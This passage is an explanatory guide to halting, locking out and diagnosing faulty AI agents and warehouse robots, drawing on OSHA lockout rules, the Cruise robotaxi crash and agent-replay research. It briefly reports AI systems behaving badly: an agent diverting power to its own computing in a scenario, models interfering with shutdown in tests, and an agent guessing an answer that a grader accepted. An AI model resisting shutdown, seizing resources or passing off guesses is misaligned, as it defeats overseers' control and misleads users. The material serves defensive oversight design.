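These conditions can conflict. A robot that has stopped in front of a fire exit is standing still, as it should be, but somebody has to move it. The definition should rank the conditions in advance, with people's safety first. It should also state how long the system can stay in this state, because stopping a frozen-food warehouse may be harmless for an hour but not for a day.

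Services that depend on the AI system are easy to overlook. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent that controls energy allocation diverts power to its own computing, which takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down when the agent is halted, and their capacity takes several days to return. A safe state for that system would have to include another source of water.

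### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Its operator, Cruise (2024), a subsidiary of General Motors, published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human driver in the next lane had hit the woman first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h), before making its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

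The car drove on because Cruise had programmed it to pull over after some collisions and make an emergency stop after more severe ones. The software wrongly located the woman at the side of the car instead of in front of it, partly because only her raised leg was in view of the laser sensors, and this error triggered the pull-over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to take it, but the software didn't register this because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map. If either the woman's location or the lane edge had been recorded correctly, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

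The pullover was supposed to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this term means only a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash, which need not be minimal. A car is usually safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, unless moving it there drags someone along. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath.

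Koopman would have had the car wait briefly for Cruise's remote assistance centre. Its staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting would have blocked a lane for longer, and Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have influenced the design. The remote staff might not have kept the car still, since the centre initially described the accident as a minor collision, but according to Cruise's interview notes, one of them had seen the pedestrian flung onto the car's bonnet. Koopman advises treating the commissioned reports as the most favourable account for Cruise, so Exponent's conclusion that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating carries extra weight.

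The car finally stopped through a much cruder mechanism. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. This put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for reduced driving ability after a malfunction, and it halted without ever recognising that she was there. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's cars had five degraded states. In the first, a car could work until the end of its shift, and in the second it could finish its trip under tighter limits before returning for repair. In the third it pulled over, in the fourth it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. This scale works well for mechanical faults, because a car that has lost most of its abilities can't safely do more than stop. After a collision, though,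 there may be good reason to keep a car where it is even if it can still drive.

After the accident, Cruise also faced the question of how many cars to lock. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident, which suggests that other Cruise cars of the same design could have responded the same way. Cruise nevertheless kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the accident an extremely rare event. The company halted driverless operations in California only when the state suspended its permits on 24 October, and it recalled 950 vehicles in November.

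Koopman thinks Cruise should have taken the fleet out of service after the accident. Locking one car could not protect against a weakness that the others shared. If Cruise could disable the post-collision pullover on every car without affecting anything else, doing so might have removed this particular danger and kept the taxis in service.

### A ladder of locks

A software agent usually offers more options between running and stopped. They form a rough ladder:

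| Lock | What it leaves running | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Everything, but more slowly or less often | The harm comes from speed or volume, as with a program that repeats the same request |
| Loss of one tool | All other tools | The harm passes through one known route |
| Read-only | Reading data and advising staff, who carry out the advice themselves | The agent's information is useful, but its actions are doubtful |
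| Pause | Jobs already issued; working state and credentials stay intact | Staff expect a short check and want to continue from the same point |
| Isolation | Possibly the program itself, but without access to anything outside | Staff don't trust the program to obey, or suspect an intruder |
| Termination | Only what has already left the system | The program or its working state is itself the problem |

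TechTarget recommends a similar range of measures and argues that slight data drift or some unplanned spending doesn't justify shutting down a whole AI system. In its own examples, though, it often suggests stronger measures. For a customer support agent that issues refunds against company policy, TechTarget suggests disabling the agent, revoking its tools and halting its current sessions. If refunds are the only problem, removing the refund tool would be enough, and the agent could keep answering questions. TechTarget's response makes more sense when nobody knows why the agent started issuing those refunds. For a financial agent that misroutes transactions, TechTarget suggests blocking all access until staff have restored the last configuration known to work, which is easier to justify because misdirected money may be hard to recover.

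A stronger intervention isn't always safer. Once staff have isolated the planner, it can no longer cancel an order or tell a robot to lower its shelf. If no other program can do those things, staff should have the planner do them before isolating it, or provide another way to do them. Terminating the planner may also destroy the working state that would have explained the fault.

Narrower restrictions have to exist before anyone needs them. According to Perez, a US directive of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and one other model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier, a program that recognises certain inputs or outputs, to block a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. The classifier was a much narrower restriction than a complete withdrawal,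 but it wasn't available on 12 June.

The warehouse would have the same problem if its planner used one credential for both ordering boxes and directing robots. Staff couldn't stop it from ordering boxes without also stopping it from directing robots. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Under this principle, each tool would have a separate credential, which would also give staff more ways to restrict the agent later.

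### When to start at the top

Starting with the smallest lock and moving up one step at a time keeps disruption low, but the fault keeps doing harm until staff reach a lock that contains it. They should go straight to the largest lock when someone could get hurt, when they can't tell how far the fault extends, or when the harm is irreversible and spreads faster than they can respond. They should also do so when a smaller lock depends on the part they suspect. For example, a read-only setting inside the planner's own program is little use if that program may have failed. The largest lock must still leave the system in a safe state, so for a chemical plant it would be the ordered shutdown, not a general power cut.

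For purely financial harm, a rough calculation helps. Suppose again that pausing the planner for an hour costs 1,000 dollars in late deliveries. Removing only its ordering tool costs 100 dollars, because staff have to order by hand. If that restriction misses the real fault, the warehouse loses 30,000 dollars during the hour. With *q* as the probability that it misses, the restriction is cheaper when

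100 + *q* × 30,000 < 1,000, or *q* < 3%.

Staff would have to be at least 97% sure that ordering was the only problem, which is difficult in the first few minutes. If someone watches the planner and pauses it after ten minutes when the restriction turns out not to work, the loss is 5,000 dollars plus the cost of pausing for the remaining 50 minutes. Staff then need to be only about 84% sure, so a restriction is much easier to justify when someone monitors what is still running.

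Staff can also start with a stricter measure and then ease it, as OpenAI did with its research runs after the Hugging Face incident. The warehouse could pause everything for five minutes, confirm that the robots are behaving normally, and replace the pause with a restriction on ordering. Staff should apply the restriction before lifting the pause, so that the faulty function doesn't run in between.

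### Three faults in the warehouse

Suppose one robot starts to drift a few centimetres to the left of its lane while the other 39 run normally. Anyone on the floor can stop it with its own button, and the planner can route traffic around it. A controlled stop is preferable if the robot is carrying a tall load. But if the steering controller is causing the drift and someone is standing nearby, the robot's power should be cut at once, provided its brakes engage when the power fails. The technician also needs to find out whether other robots have the same fault. If all 40 received a software update that morning, or a second one starts drifting, the lock should cover every robot with the update.

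Conflicting routes are more dangerous. If the planner sends two robots into the same aisle from opposite ends, slowing them down would soften the collision without preventing it. Pausing the planner isn't enough either, since the robots would carry on with the jobs they already have. The technician should stop all the robots from the wall panel while the remote operator pauses the planner. The robots should use their own sensors and brakes to stop where they are, rather than drive to their parking bays, because the planner would have to work out the routes there and its routing is faulty. If a robot stops across a fire exit, it can be moved by hand once the technician has isolated it and the others are still.

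If the planner places orders that nobody asked for but directs the robots normally, a restriction is the better choice. The monitoring program can revoke the ordering credential without waiting for a person, and the robots can keep working while the remote operator watches them. Limiting the planner to two orders an hour would only slow the losses. Staff can place urgent orders by hand and ask the suppliers to cancel the planner's unwanted orders.

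The orders may show that this lock covers too little of the system. If they list an unfamiliar delivery address, somebody may have gained control of the planner, and an intruder who can order goods may also be able to direct robots. The technician should then stop all the robots, and the remote operator should isolate the planner completely.

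## Applying the lock and checking that it holds

The remote operator has found an unfamiliar delivery address in the planner's orders and wants to isolate the planner. The technician has used the wall panel to stop the robots. At 14:00 the operator ends the planner's program, and her screen shows it as stopped. But all 40 robots still hold jobs in memory, and 12 stock orders are waiting in a queue. A supervisor program that restarts the planner whenever it crashes will start a new copy after 60 seconds. The planner is stopped but not yet locked out, which will take several more steps.

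### The sequence for machines and agents

OSHA's lockout rule requires employers to follow six steps in order. The right-hand column, which is not part of the rule, gives an equivalent for an AI agent.

| Step | On a machine | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Know the type and amount of energy, its dangers and how to control it | List the running copies, sub-agents, credentials, schedulers and queues |
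| Shut down | Turn the machine off in an orderly way | Switch off automatic restarts, refuse new work, save the state and logs, end the program |
| Isolate | Operate every device needed to cut off the energy | Revoke credentials, end open sessions, block network access |
| Attach the lock | Fix a lock to each of those devices | Enter a lock that every program able to start the agent must check |
| Deal with stored energy | Release, disconnect or restrain it | Finish, cancel or hold each in-flight action |
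| Verify | Confirm the isolation before starting work | Try to start the agent and use its credentials, and confirm that both fail |

The order sometimes has to change for software. If an agent is doing harm, or an intruder may control it, staff should revoke its credentials before they shut it down. Revoking them cuts off most of the agent's outside access and leaves the program's memory intact for diagnosis.

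### Listing what has to stop

OSHA lets employers skip the written procedure only for very simple machines. The machine must have a single energy source that is easy to identify and no stored energy that could endanger anyone. One lock must be enough to secure it, and the employer must have had no accident in which such a machine started unexpectedly during servicing. The exception has other conditions, but the planner already doesn't meet several of these. The warehouse therefore needs a written list of everything that has to stop. It should draw up the list before anything goes wrong and keep it where the planner can't change it.

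The list should include the planner's program, the server it runs on and any standby copy elsewhere. It should also include the supervisor program, the scheduled job that starts the planner's loop every ten minutes, the order queue, and every credential with the services that accept it. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, are easy to miss. The planner might start one to compare suppliers' prices. The sub-agent may run on a different server with its own credential, and on many operating systems it can keep running after the planner has ended.

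Even a careful list goes out of date, so staff should compare it with the logs of the services the planner uses. If the supplier's log shows calls with the planner's credential from two servers, and the list contains only one of them, either another copy is running or somebody has stolen the credential.

### Switching off automatic restarts

A supervisor program spares the warehouse many short interruptions by restarting programs that crash, but it also restarts programs that were stopped deliberately. When the operator ends the planner at 14:00, a new copy starts at 14:01, loads the saved job list and carries on. If her checklist takes eight minutes and stopping the supervisor is the last step, the planner runs for seven of those minutes.

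She should therefore change the supervisor's setting for the planner from "keep running" to "keep stopped" before ending the planner. This is better than killing the supervisor, because the operating system may restart it, and it may also manage other programs that the site needs. She also has to disable the scheduled job, which would otherwise restart the planner within ten minutes, and any standby copy that takes over when the main one stops responding.

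It is more reliable to have all these programs check for a lock before starting the planner, so that a single entry blocks them all. The designers have to decide what happens if the supervisor can't reach the lock store. The safe choice is to treat a missing answer as a lock, although a planner that crashes while the store is unavailable will then stay down until the store returns.

This should seldom happen. If the planner crashes once a month and the lock store is unavailable for two hours a year, the expected number of crashes during an outage is

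12 × 2/8,760 ≈ 0.0027 a year,

or about one in 365 years. The real figure would be higher, because one network failure can cause both problems, but the warehouse could probably accept even one such delay a year.

### Saving the state and logs

Before ending the program, the operator should save the planner's working memory, job list and logs, along with its model version and instructions. If the planner runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), she can take a snapshot that copies the machine's memory and disk together. She should store the saved copy where the planner can't alter it. If saving it would let the harm continue, she should cut off the planner's access first.

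There is little law on what to keep. Perez found one partial rule in force, in China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services. A provider that restricts or stops such a service because of a major security threat must store the relevant records. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its telemetry (the data recorded while it runs).

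### Six places to halt an agent

Staff also have to decide where to cut the agent off. Perez identifies at least six places where people can halt an agentic system:

| Place | What a halt there leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions it has already issued, which other programs may still carry out | Model provider |
| The interfaces to tools | The agent's program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
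| The program's server | The model, which other users can still call; someone can also start the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The agent's program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The processors | Chips already in use, because export controls govern who may acquire them, not whether they run | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Everything the agent has already changed elsewhere; the cut may also damage the logs | Utility or data centre |

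A halt at any one of the places in the table is only partial, and the table is not a shutdown sequence. None of these halts reverses a payment or recalls a message.

The warehouse controls the planner's access to tools and, through its account with the cloud operator, the server the program runs on. It can't switch off the model's servers, which also serve other customers. But it can revoke its own key to the model, which stops the planner from getting new output and affects nobody else. Cutting the power would be a poor way to stop the planner, because it could destroy the logs and would leave the orders in place.

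Perez doesn't claim the list is complete. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Cutting off their access to it would have been another way to interrupt them. Anyone who runs several agents should therefore list the folders, databases and message channels they share.

Several companies may have to act together to stop one agent, but Perez found no law that requires them to help one another. No law in force covers halting a deployment at its servers, processors or power supply either. Perez illustrates the weakness of voluntary cooperation with Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do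 anything because members would quit.

Perez wants a law under which every party needed to stop an agent is bound by a plan before the agent goes into service. Without such a law, the warehouse could put a modest version of the plan into its contracts with the model provider and the cloud operator. The companies would agree on who may request a halt, which number to call at night and how quickly the other company must respond.

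### Credentials that outlive their revocation

Many services exchange a credential for a temporary pass, often called a token, and then check only the token until it expires. If the supplier's tokens last an hour and the planner obtained one at 13:55, it could keep placing orders until 14:55, even if the operator revokes the credential at 14:02. So she also has to ask the supplier to end the planner's open sessions, and in the meantime she can block the planner's server from reaching the supplier.

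Using both measures is sensible even when the supplier responds quickly. When employers use a tag on equipment that could take a lock, OSHA requires extra protection to make up for the missing lock, such as opening another disconnecting device or removing a valve handle. Software isolation is also weaker than a padlock, so it's worth adding a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first. The network block still works if the supplier is slow to end a session, and the revoked credential protects the warehouse if someone starts the planner on another server.

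### OSHA's position since 2019

Under OSHA's lockout rule, revoking a credential or blocking network access does not count as isolating a machine. That position has not changed since May 2019, when OSHA asked for information on control-circuit devices and robotics. In May 2026, OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation*, an index of the agency's documents on the rule, listed no resulting proposal. The index is incomplete, but it would probably include a proposed change to the rule.

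The later entries are mostly paperwork notices and decisions on variances, which let a single employer protect workers by other means without changing the rule for anyone else. In 2021 the agency granted Gestamp West Virginia a permanent variance, and in 2023 it revoked one held by Nucor Steel Connecticut.

The agency planned to publish a proposal by November 2026, which would be its first formal step since the request toward changing how the rule treats these devices. The agenda entry, reproduced by SAFTENG, classes the proposal as deregulatory. This suggests that the agency wants to permit some control-circuit devices, though the details could still exclude most of them. It is also unclear how much of the proposal would concern robots.

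### Settling in-flight actions

OSHA's rule requires workers to make a machine's stored energy safe before they begin work. The warehouse has to do the same with the planner's orders and the robots' jobs.

Suppose the 12 orders are in a separate program that sends one to a supplier every minute. The program uses its own credential, so it keeps running after the operator ends the planner and revokes the planner's credentials. When she reaches it at 14:03, it has sent three orders. The supplier has accepted two and hasn't replied to the third. She asks the supplier to cancel the accepted orders and to look up the third by its order number.

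The other nine orders are still in the queue. She should move them to a separate list where nothing is sent without a person's approval. If she just turned the queue off, a colleague who turned it back on to send an urgent order would send those nine as well. She shouldn't delete them either, because they may show where the unfamiliar address came from.

A short delay in the queue would have made this much easier. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect for certain actions, so that someone can intervene. If the queue had held each order for 15 minutes and all 12 had arrived within the previous ten minutes, none would have left by 14:03. A 15-minute wait for cardboard boxes would hardly affect the warehouse. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose possible harm justifies them, and would make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

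The robots' jobs are stored in the planner's list, the fleet management software and each robot's own memory. The wall panel has stopped the wheels without deleting any jobs, so anyone who resets it could start all 40 robots moving again. The operator therefore cancels the jobs in the fleet software and waits for each robot to confirm. Thirty-eight confirm, but the other two are out of radio contact behind steel shelving and might still move if they received an old command later. The technician finds them, checks that their loads are supported and takes out their batteries.

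New work can also build up during a lock. In the warehouse, the sales system might keep sending the planner 75 restocking requests an hour. After a four-hour lock, 300 would be waiting, and the planner could act on all of them as soon as it restarted. Staff should divert the requests to a manual list and check periodically that none are reaching the planner. Similarly, where stored energy could return to a dangerous level, OSHA requires workers to keep verifying the isolation until the job is done or the danger has passed.

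### What the lock record contains

OSHA requires the locks on machines to share a colour, shape or size within a facility, and forbids employers from using them for anything else. A software lock likewise needs its own status. If the warehouse used one "disabled" setting for locks, overnight maintenance and unpaid invoices, an accountant who cleared the setting after paying an invoice would also remove the lock.

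The operator's lock record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | The operator's name and direct telephone number |
| Reason | Orders to a delivery address that nobody recognises; possible intruder |
| Scope | The planner, its price-comparison agent, the order queue and all 40 robots; battery charging continues |
| Time | Applied at 14:05; verified at 14:20 |
| Conditions for release | Staff know where the address came from, have replaced the credentials and have settled every order and job |

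A named person should hold the lock, because colleagues can't tell from a shared login whom to call. The recorded reason should describe what staff saw and mark any explanation as a guess. If staff record a suspected intrusion as fact, the next shift may look only for an intruder. It also helps to set the release conditions when the lock is applied, because staff will be tempted to accept weaker ones three hours later, with lorries waiting.

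One system may need several locks at once. When a group services a machine, OSHA requires each authorized employee to put a personal lock on the shared lockbox or a similar device when starting work. The technician at robot 17 should likewise have his own entry, which stays in force even if the operator clears hers.

The record belongs in a store that the planner can't write to. If the planner could change it, a routine that deletes old files might remove a lock by mistake, and an intruder who controlled the planner could remove it on purpose. Perez also reports that some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the lock can't depend on the model's cooperation.

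The store needs separate accounts that neither the planner nor its sub-agents can use. Staff should be able to add entries but not overwrite old ones, so that the history of each lock stays intact. The supervisor program needs to check only whether a lock exists. The reason for the lock should be hidden from the planner too, because an intruder could otherwise find out what staff suspect.

### Reboots and expiry dates

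A pause setting often exists only in a program's working memory. If the server reboots after a power failure or an overnight update, the program loads its normal settings and starts work. Restoring a backup made before the planner was locked can have the same effect. OSHA requires physical locks and tags to withstand their surroundings for as long as they are likely to be in place, and a tag's fastener must hold against a pull of at least 50 pounds (about 220 newtons). A software lock has to withstand reboots, updates, restored backups and moves to another server. It should be in permanent storage outside the planner's server and its backups, and every program that can start the planner should check it first.

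A lock shouldn't expire by itself either, because staff would have to guess how long the work will take when they know least about the fault. Suppose the technician expects to free robot 17 within an hour and sets his lock to end at 15:00. The wrap has damaged the axle, so he is still under the robot when the lock expires.

People forget locks, which is the argument for making them expire. A technician might go home and leave the warehouse unable to use its planner until morning. Setting a review time solves most of this problem. At the review time of 15:00, the software calls the lock holder, then the shift manager if the holder doesn't answer, and the lock stays in force until a person clears it.

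Perez recommends that government orders halting AI activity expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. That is a reasonable limit on official power, but a system shouldn't restart just because an order expires. The company would regain the right to run its system but would still have to decide whether doing so was safe.

Permission to run is different, because the system stops when the permission expires. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop unless someone keeps renewing their authorization. Stopping a processor by mistake is usually safer than wrongly letting it run. The value of such a scheme would depend on who decides whether to renew the authorization, and on what evidence.

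### Trying to start it

OSHA requires an authorized employee to verify the isolation before work begins, and the employer's procedure must specify how to test it. The rule's text doesn't specifically require anyone to try starting the machine, but maintenance crews commonly do. They check that everyone is clear, press the start button, see that nothing happens and return the control to "off".

AI rules rarely require even this much. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must notify one another and the authorities about risks and corrective action, but Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

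To check that the lock holds, the operator has to watch for longer than the longest automatic restart interval. A glance at the screen at 14:00:30 would have shown the planner off, but the supervisor was due to restart it half a minute later. The longest interval here is the scheduled job's ten minutes, so watching for fifteen, from 14:05 to 14:20, leaves some margin. For jobs that run only once a night or once a week, she has to check the settings instead.

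While she waits, she can test the barriers separately. A refused start shows only that the lock on starting works, and the planner's credentials might still be valid. She should test the credentials first, so that the planner can't do much if the start succeeds.

From another computer that can reach the supplier, she uses the revoked credential to make a harmless request, such as asking for the name on the account. The supplier's server should refuse it. The request might also fail because the server is down, so she repeats it with a valid credential, which should work. Electricians take a similar precaution when they try their voltage tester on a live circuit before and after testing a dead one. She should also test any token the planner still holds, because a service may keep accepting a token after it refuses the credential.

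Next, with everyone clear of the robots, a colleague presses "resume" from his own login. The software should refuse and display the operator's name. The operator then sends the start command that the supervisor program uses, because a greyed-out button doesn't prove that the command itself is blocked. Finally, she tries to send a job to one robot that still has its battery. If any of these attempts succeeds, nobody should go near the robots until she has found and fixed the fault.

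The technician should be able to check the result himself. According to the title of one OSHA letter, authorized employees in a group lockout must have the opportunity to verify the isolation. A telephone call from the remote centre would give him only the operator's word. He should see his own lock on the wall panel and watch from outside the aisle while the operator sends the test job. If the robots stay still, he takes out robot 17's battery, presses its start button and, if nothing moves, begins to cut the wrap away.

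## Diagnosing the fault while the system is locked

At 14:20 the operator has confirmed that the lock on the planner holds, but nobody knows yet where the unfamiliar delivery address came from. In the aisle, the technician has cut the wrap away from robot 17 and suspects that the wrap bent the axle. The lock is meant to keep the wheel from turning and the planner from running, but a bent axle shows up when the wheel turns, and a planner writes wrong addresses only while it is running.

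Staff can avoid most of this conflict by running less than the whole system. The table lists four ways to do this. Each tends to reveal more than the one above it, but at a higher risk or cost, so staff should go only as far down the table as the fault requires.

| Way of working | What runs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and saved state | Nothing | What the planner received, wrote and did | Why the model wrote it |
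| Replay | A copy with recorded inputs and no live credentials | Whether the fault recurs, and whether a change removes it | Faults that depend on current data |
| Recorded-output run | A copy with current data, whose orders go into a file | What the planner would do today | What happens after a real order |
| Limited live test | One part of the real system, for a few minutes | Faults in hardware, networks or other companies' systems | Rare faults |

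### Saving the evidence first

The operator saved the planner's working memory, job list and logs before she ended the program. Much of the other evidence is elsewhere, and some of it won't last long.

| Evidence | Where it is | What could destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations and messages that the planner read | Temporary files on its server | A restart or a clean-up routine |
| Working memory of the price-comparison agent | That agent's server | Ending the agent's program |
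| Calls made with the planner's credentials | The supplier's logs | The supplier's normal deletion date |
| Fault codes and recent movements of robot 17 | The robot's controller | Removing the battery, if the controller keeps them in working memory |
| The wrap and the axle | The aisle | The repair |

Cutting the power or restarting the system erases working memory, and a restart may also overwrite old logs. Software that records an agent's progress helps only with what it recorded. *StateM* (2026) describes a system that lets a restarted agent look up its current stage and unresolved checks but can't reconstruct unsaved work or restore the model's hidden context.

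Staff should therefore first save whatever will disappear soonest and ask the supplier and the model provider to keep their logs. They should then examine copies, not the originals. Photographing the wheel takes a few seconds, and downloading the robot's fault codes may be as quick. But if the technician has to reach into the robot and can't download the codes first, he should still remove the battery and accept losing them.

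It also helps to check whether anyone has changed the settings. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the agency's technical manual, recommends comparing checksums of a robot's safety settings. A checksum is a short code computed from the settings. If any setting has changed since the last inspection, the checksum will almost certainly differ. The same method works for the planner's instructions and configuration files.

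### Reading the record

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) uses the term "trajectory" for the recorded sequence of an agent's observations, reasoning steps and tool calls, and compares it to the execution trace that programmers use to debug ordinary software. The simplest way for staff to read a trajectory is backwards, from the harmful action to the earliest step at which the wrong value appears.

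Diagnosing a fault from the logs is slow when several agents exchange thousands of messages. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a program trained to predict which events in a log mattered most, without rerunning anything. On types of log it hadn't seen before, its recall within five suggestions was 0.93, up from 0.73. A tool like this could help staff decide where to look first, though they would still have to check its suggestions.

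The log may not explain why the model made a mistake. The model's written reasoning is also output, and it may be a plausible account that had little to do with the result. To find out whether a particular input caused the error, staff have to change that input and run the model again.

### Replaying the fault in a copy

A replay runs a copy of the agent on recorded inputs. The copy should have no credentials that a supplier or a robot would accept, and the network should block it from reaching them. Otherwise the copy could send instructions to suppliers and robots while the original agent is locked.

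*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. Each record holds the input, the output and details such as the model version and its sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words. In a full replay, every step returns its recorded output, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model. This lets engineers test the ordinary code between the steps.

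Their software can also run selected steps live and take the rest from the record. In one example, an agent misread a request to trade about $1,000 of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay reused the agent's recorded request but ran a corrected trading tool live, and the tool blocked the sale. The method also distinguished faulty from corrected code in the other five incidents they tried. When they replayed the tool's recorded output as well, the test failed even with the corrected code, because that code never ran.

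Chawla and Koul built all six incidents themselves and used simulated models, so the results show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often it would find a real fault. Of the 192 small changes they made to the corrected tools, 110 were undetectable with these recordings because each recording tested only one input. Recordings also leave out some of what an agent depends on, so a tool that reads a clock or a database may return something different when it runs again. If a live step could delete files or send money, Chawla and Koul recommend running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect anything real.

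### Why one clean replay proves little

Language models can give different answers to the same question, partly because they often choose among likely words at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that models on shared servers still vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can decide between them, and everything the agent does afterwards may change. A model that runs on a local machine, handles one request at a time and starts from a fixed random seed replays exactly. The warehouse can't arrange this because it rents its model from a provider.

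In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of web tasks by three multi-agent systems and reran each task three times at temperature zero. The same failure recurred in about 68% of the reruns, but only 41% of the cases failed the same way all three times. Replaying the recorded steps up to the point of failure, then letting the system continue live, raised these figures to 81% and 52%. In one replay, Wikipedia's server rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

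Suppose staff think a fix is as likely as not to have worked, and that the unfixed fault appears in 68% of replays. A working fix always gives a clean replay, while a useless one does so 32% of the time. After one clean replay, the probability that the fix worked is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32) ≈ 76%.

If there is a 50% chance that the fault has been fixed, and the unfixed fault would appear in only one replay in ten, a single clean replay raises that chance to 53%. One clean run is rarely enough to justify release after a fault in the model's behaviour.

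A successful result can also hide the original fault. One system that Luan and colleagues tested had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages it retrieved didn't contain the data. On a rerun it answered 30%, which the automatic grader accepted, although the system had written that it was relying on general weather patterns. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

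Complete reruns repaired only 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. Intervening once at a suspicious step, with an instruction based on what had gone wrong there, repaired about 20%. That rate is still low, and the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step and how much from the instruction. But the result suggests that staff should look for the faulty step before rerunning everything.

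### Recording outputs without carrying them out

Some faults depend on today's stock levels or a supplier's latest price list, which an old recording doesn't contain. Staff can give the copy current data through a read-only credential and divert its orders into a file. They then compare these with the orders people are placing by hand.

When the copy places an order, no boxes arrive, so the stock stays low and the copy may order the same boxes again ten minutes later. Staff could mistake this for the original fault. A dummy supplier that confirms orders and adds them to a simulated stock record solves most of the problem, but it will behave like the real supplier only in ways that somebody thought to program. Some read requests also have side effects, such as marking a message as read, so staff need to check what the credential permits.

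### Testing a locked machine

A technician repairing a machine can't test its axle on a copy. OSHA's lockout rule allows workers to remove a lock temporarily when they have to power a machine to test or position it, if they follow five steps in order.

| OSHA's step | At robot 17 |
|---|---|
| Clear away tools and materials | The technician removes his knife and the loose wrap |
| Remove people from the area | He checks that nobody else is in the aisle and stands clear of the robot's path |
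| Remove the locks | He clears his own lock; the operator takes robot 17 out of hers and leaves everything else locked |
| Power the machine and test it | He refits the battery and drives the robot forward two metres |
| Isolate it and lock it again | He takes the battery out, both locks go back on, and he checks that the robot won't start |

The last step is the easiest to skip, because the technician may only want to look at the wheel again briefly. The exception covers only the test, so any further repair needs the full lockout sequence again, including verification. If the robot's manufacturer sends an engineer, OSHA also requires the two employers to tell each other about their lockout procedures.

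Sometimes a fault is visible only from close up. According to OSHA, when someone has to work on a robot with the power on, inside the space its guards normally protect, the robot should be in manual mode. In this mode a person drives the robot from a hand-held control. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article on the international standard for industrial robots, describes a mode selector that locks in each position, for example with a removable key. *Safe Working Procedures*, part of an ABB robot manual, says that manual mode also blocks commands from a computer link or a remote control panel. On a robot with this feature, the remote operator's "resume" in the original accident would have had no effect while the technician had the key in his pocket.

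The hand-held control normally includes an enabling device, a switch that the person must keep pressed for the robot to move. In the common three-position design, the robot stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, since a frightened person may do either. The ABB manual tells users to release the switch as soon as the robot no longer has to move, and never to disable it.

Speed matters as well. The second part of the standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, limits reduced speed to 250 millimetres a second, according to a summary by IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. OSHA's manual, which relies on an American standard from 2012, gives the same figure for programming a robot by hand. At that speed, if the technician takes half a second to let go of the switch, the robot travels 125 millimetres before it begins to brake. At two metres a second, it would travel one metre. ISO (2025) wrote the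 standard for industrial robots in workplaces that exclude the public. The warehouse's mobile robots may come under a different standard, so the technician should check the robots' manual before relying on this limit.

Even with these measures, a powered robot is less safe than an isolated one. OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan which found that many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than normal operation. In one case in the manual, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the robot struck him. Dirt on the reflector had kept the robot stopped, as the wrap may have done with robot 17. OSHA also warns that people who feel pressure to restart quickly skip steps and overlook where their colleagues are standing.

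### Tracing the unfamiliar address

While the technician deals with the axle, the operator looks for the source of the address. Her lock stays in force on everything in the lock record while she reads. She saved the memory of the price-comparison agent's program before ending it, and she now copies the documents the agent downloaded.

Eight of the 12 orders were for one packaging supplier, and five of those eight carry the strange address. The supplier's log shows calls only from the planner's usual server. She traces the address to a quotation that the price-comparison agent downloaded at 13:40. She phones the supplier on a number from an old invoice and learns that the address belongs to its returns depot. The supplier added it to its quotations that morning, under the heading "Address". An intruder now looks unlikely, though the lock record still lists one as possible.

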